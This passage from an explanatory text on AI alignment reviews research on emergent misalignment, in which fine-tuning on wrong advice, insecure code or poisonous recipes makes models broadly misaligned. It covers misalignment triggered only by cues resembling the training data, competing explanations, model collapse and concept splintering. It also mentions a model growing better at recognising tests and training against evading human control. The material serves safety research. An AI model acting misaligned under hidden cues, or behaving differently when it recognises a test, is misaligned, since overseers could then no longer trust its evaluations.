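Wrong answers in subjects other than programming have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and every set caused more misalignment than insecure code did. When they mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. The misalignment also seemed easy to reverse. After 35 short training steps, 0.1% of the insecure-code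 model's answers were misaligned if those steps used secure code, and 0.5% if they used correct health advice.

Later tests showed that such repairs can be incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions with and without a cue that resembled the training data.

| Model and training data | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
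|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations | Answer formatted as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Same | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Question presented as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | One question about a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
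| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless conversations | Answer formatted as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |

Harmless data had shrunk the region of misaligned answers so that it covered only inputs resembling the bad examples and excluded standard questions. The last row is more encouraging, because later training on harmless data removed nearly all the effect even with the cue. The teaching dataset also looks less harmless than it first did, although GPT-4o showed almost no effect from it (0.3% with the cue).

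Models differ greatly in how strongly they react. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. For each kind they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so a rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relation to model size. Neither extreme is easy to interpret. Ministral also lost some general ability, which can look like misalignment, and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen because of its unusual design. Each combination had only one training run.

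A single misalignment score also leaves out much of the change. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues suggest that language models learn to imitate many kinds of characters from their original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in GPT-4o that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced their misalignment.

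Nadaf tested this idea on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning the model, Nadaf found a few directions that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one saying the same words. Removing these directions during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the misaligned answers may have disappeared only because the training failed.

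Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for parts shared by three small models, each fine-tuned on one kind of bad advice: medical, financial or sports. They ranked attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens, by how far each moved the activations toward misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in every model. In a test with only nine questions, restoring the original outputs of each model's top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for the medical model, 51% to 13% for the financial model and 42% to 11% for the sports model.

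Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that closeness to the training data explains emergent misalignment better than a change of character does. They measured how far a question's activations were from the average activations for the fine-tuning data, using the model before fine-tuning. Questions further away got less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Presenting the same content in another format, such as by rewriting advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

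Li and colleagues also question whether misaligned models share one direction. The directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Haseeb and Tahir's three datasets all consist of advice, so the shared heads might reflect that format.

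In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) link misalignment to a conflict between what a model learns to say and what it still represents as true. They trained a model on wrong but harmless answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on slightly wrong solutions to over 60% after training on the most absurd ones.

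The model then learned false versions of 12 news events. Misalignment was higher where a truth probe still scored the real event as more likely to be true after training (correlation 0.96, excluding one outlier). For 11 of the 12 events, the model was less misaligned when its training data described a coherent world in which the false event had happened than when it had simply learned to assert the event.

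These results partly conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found slightly more misalignment after subtly wrong advice than after obviously wrong advice. Their scoring may explain some of the difference, because they counted absurd answers as incoherent, and obviously wrong advice led to more of them.

In another 2026 paper, Anna Soligo and colleagues proposed that training leads more easily to a broadly harmful solution than to a narrow one, much as it often favors simple features.

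Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved, because the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, datasets and training methods. The explanations could also all be true. The control with the teaching purpose tests the explanation based on implied intention, which predicts less misalignment in that control. But Nadaf's own fine-tuned models gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers after ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the teaching version.

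### Training on a model's own output

Web pages increasingly contain text and pictures generated by models, so new models partly learn from the output of older ones. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied chains of models in which each trained on data generated by the one before. Rare cases disappeared first, and after enough generations the output had little of the original variety, an effect they called model collapse.

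Sampling alone can make a rare category disappear. Suppose one bird in 1,000 in the training data is a penguin, and each model generates 1,000 birds as training data for the next. The chance that none of them is a penguin is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens and the next model learns only the frequencies in its data, neither it nor any later model will generate a penguin. A species that makes up a tenth of the birds has almost no chance of vanishing this way.

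Losing rare cases can also move a boundary. In the earlier example of two categories centred at 0 and 4 with equal shares, the data for the second might come from such a chain. Each model calculates the mean and variance of 100 values and generates 100 new values from the bell curve with that mean and variance. The usual formula divides by the number of values, which underestimates the variance by 1% on average, so after 100 generations the expected variance falls from 1 to 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If the mean stays at 4, the boundary moves from 2 to about 2.42. The share of real members of the second category that fall on the wrong side then rises from 2.3% to 5.7%. The additional misclassified members are all unusual ones near the category's edge.

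Keeping real data limits the damage. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in every generation of a small language model, its performance declined only slightly. Later in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two ways of training each generation: replacing the old data with new data, or adding the new data to the old. For linear regression, they proved that the error from noise grows in proportion to the number of generations when data are replaced. When data accumulate, generation n adds only 1/n² as much of this error as the first, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the initial error. Accumulation also keeps rare cases from the original data in the training set.

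### When the features of a category come apart

So far the labels have kept their meaning. Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when someone replaces a simple model of the world with a more detailed one and an old concept no longer has a single clear meaning in it. One of Armstrong's examples is a factory that sorts two kinds of object. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that stay dark at night, and bleggs are blue, furry eggs that glow. A classifier could learn the score

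cube + 0.5·smooth + 0.5·dark − red,

where each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if not, and call an object a rube if the score is above 0.5.

| Object | Score | Label from this score | Label from colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, smooth, dark cube | 1 | Rube | Rube |
| Blue, furry, glowing egg | 0 | Blegg | Blegg |
| Red, furry, glowing egg | −1 | Blegg | Rube |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 2 | Rube | Blegg |

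The score counts redness as evidence against a rube, yet it classifies every ordinary object correctly. The two rules can disagree only on objects that mix features of rubes and bleggs. As with the stars and moons, the original labels don't determine which rule is right. Armstrong applies this to happiness in *Reward splintering for AI design*. Happiness is a label for several things that usually occur together, including a sense of well-being, certain brain chemicals, genuine smiles and saying "I am happy". A future technology might produce some of these without the others.

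Armstrong proposes that an AI system compare its old model with its new one. If several natural ways of extending a concept to the new model give different answers, the system should act cautiously or ask a person. Working out the right extension is the concept extrapolation that the tank experiment tried to automate. "Natural" is again hard to define, because the rule "red objects, except the one that arrived this morning" fits all the earlier examples as well as "red objects" does. Armstrong therefore requires an extension to be simple, but gives no exact measure of simplicity.

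One critic argued that the idea combines two separate problems. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs can be given a white cat without any change to its own model. Engineers can watch for such unfamiliar inputs, but to prevent splintering, they must control how a system adds new features. Armstrong answered that solutions to one problem may help with the other. The critic agreed that the responses could be similar once something has gone wrong, but warned that no measure of uncertainty will detect every dangerous case in advance.

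### Broadening the training set

In 2026, AI safety researchers discussed a proposal to extend alignment training to the most concerning situations, instead of hoping that good behaviour in ordinary conversations carries over to them. In the proposal's analogy, a network learns to recognise forks from examples with three or five tines. A fork with four tines lies between these examples, one with six lies just beyond them, and a wooden one with two tines, seen from below, is far away. Developers would add training examples of rare, high-stakes decisions, such as whether to evade human control, and vary details that shouldn't matter, such as length and setting.

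The results on conditional misalignment give some support to varying the setting, since the models there behaved well in one context and badly in another. Direct evidence is scarce, and there are several objections:

- One critic replied that Anthropic seemed to have tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model became better at recognising tests. Good behaviour in a recognised test says little about behaviour elsewhere. The proposal's author called this bad news for alignment and suggested more varied contexts as a partial remedy.
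- Nobody knows which features of a situation matter. With 20 features and ten possible values for each, there are 10^20 combinations, far too many to cover.
- The new training may conflict with the rest. The proposal itself warns that if other training rewards seeking power, a capable model might reason its way past a lesson that it has no such goal.
- Good examples can have bad effects. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that fine-tuning on well-behaved examples increased misalignment in a matching test domain for all four models it studied. Results in other domains hardly changed, so a general test could miss the problem.

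### From one version of a model to the next

If an update changes no logit by more than 1, the gap between any two logits changes by at most 2, so every input whose highest logit exceeded the next highest by more than 2 keeps its label. Inputs near the old boundary switch first. But engineers can measure the change only on inputs they test, and fine-tuning can have large effects on inputs far from the new data.

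Measurements of the model before fine-tuning can help predict where those effects will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations for a question before fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Nadaf calculated how much the direction of the first training step would favour misaligned answers to each question. This estimate correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change, even after 375 steps, but it mostly identified questions whose answers would shift under almost any training.

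Making such predictions requires both the starting model and the new data. A prediction for one model can't be assumed to hold for another, because the eight models in Domingues and colleagues' study reacted so differently to the same datasets.

A boundary measured among activations needs more care than one measured by labels, because an update may rotate the activations, as in the example of the cats and dogs. Engineers can run a fixed set of labelled inputs through each version and refit the probe each time. To check a boundary measured by labels, they can compare the two versions' answers to the same inputs. The set should include inputs that resemble each new batch of training data, because GPT-4o's misaligned answers after training on the fish recipes appeared only when a question mentioned fishing or the sea.
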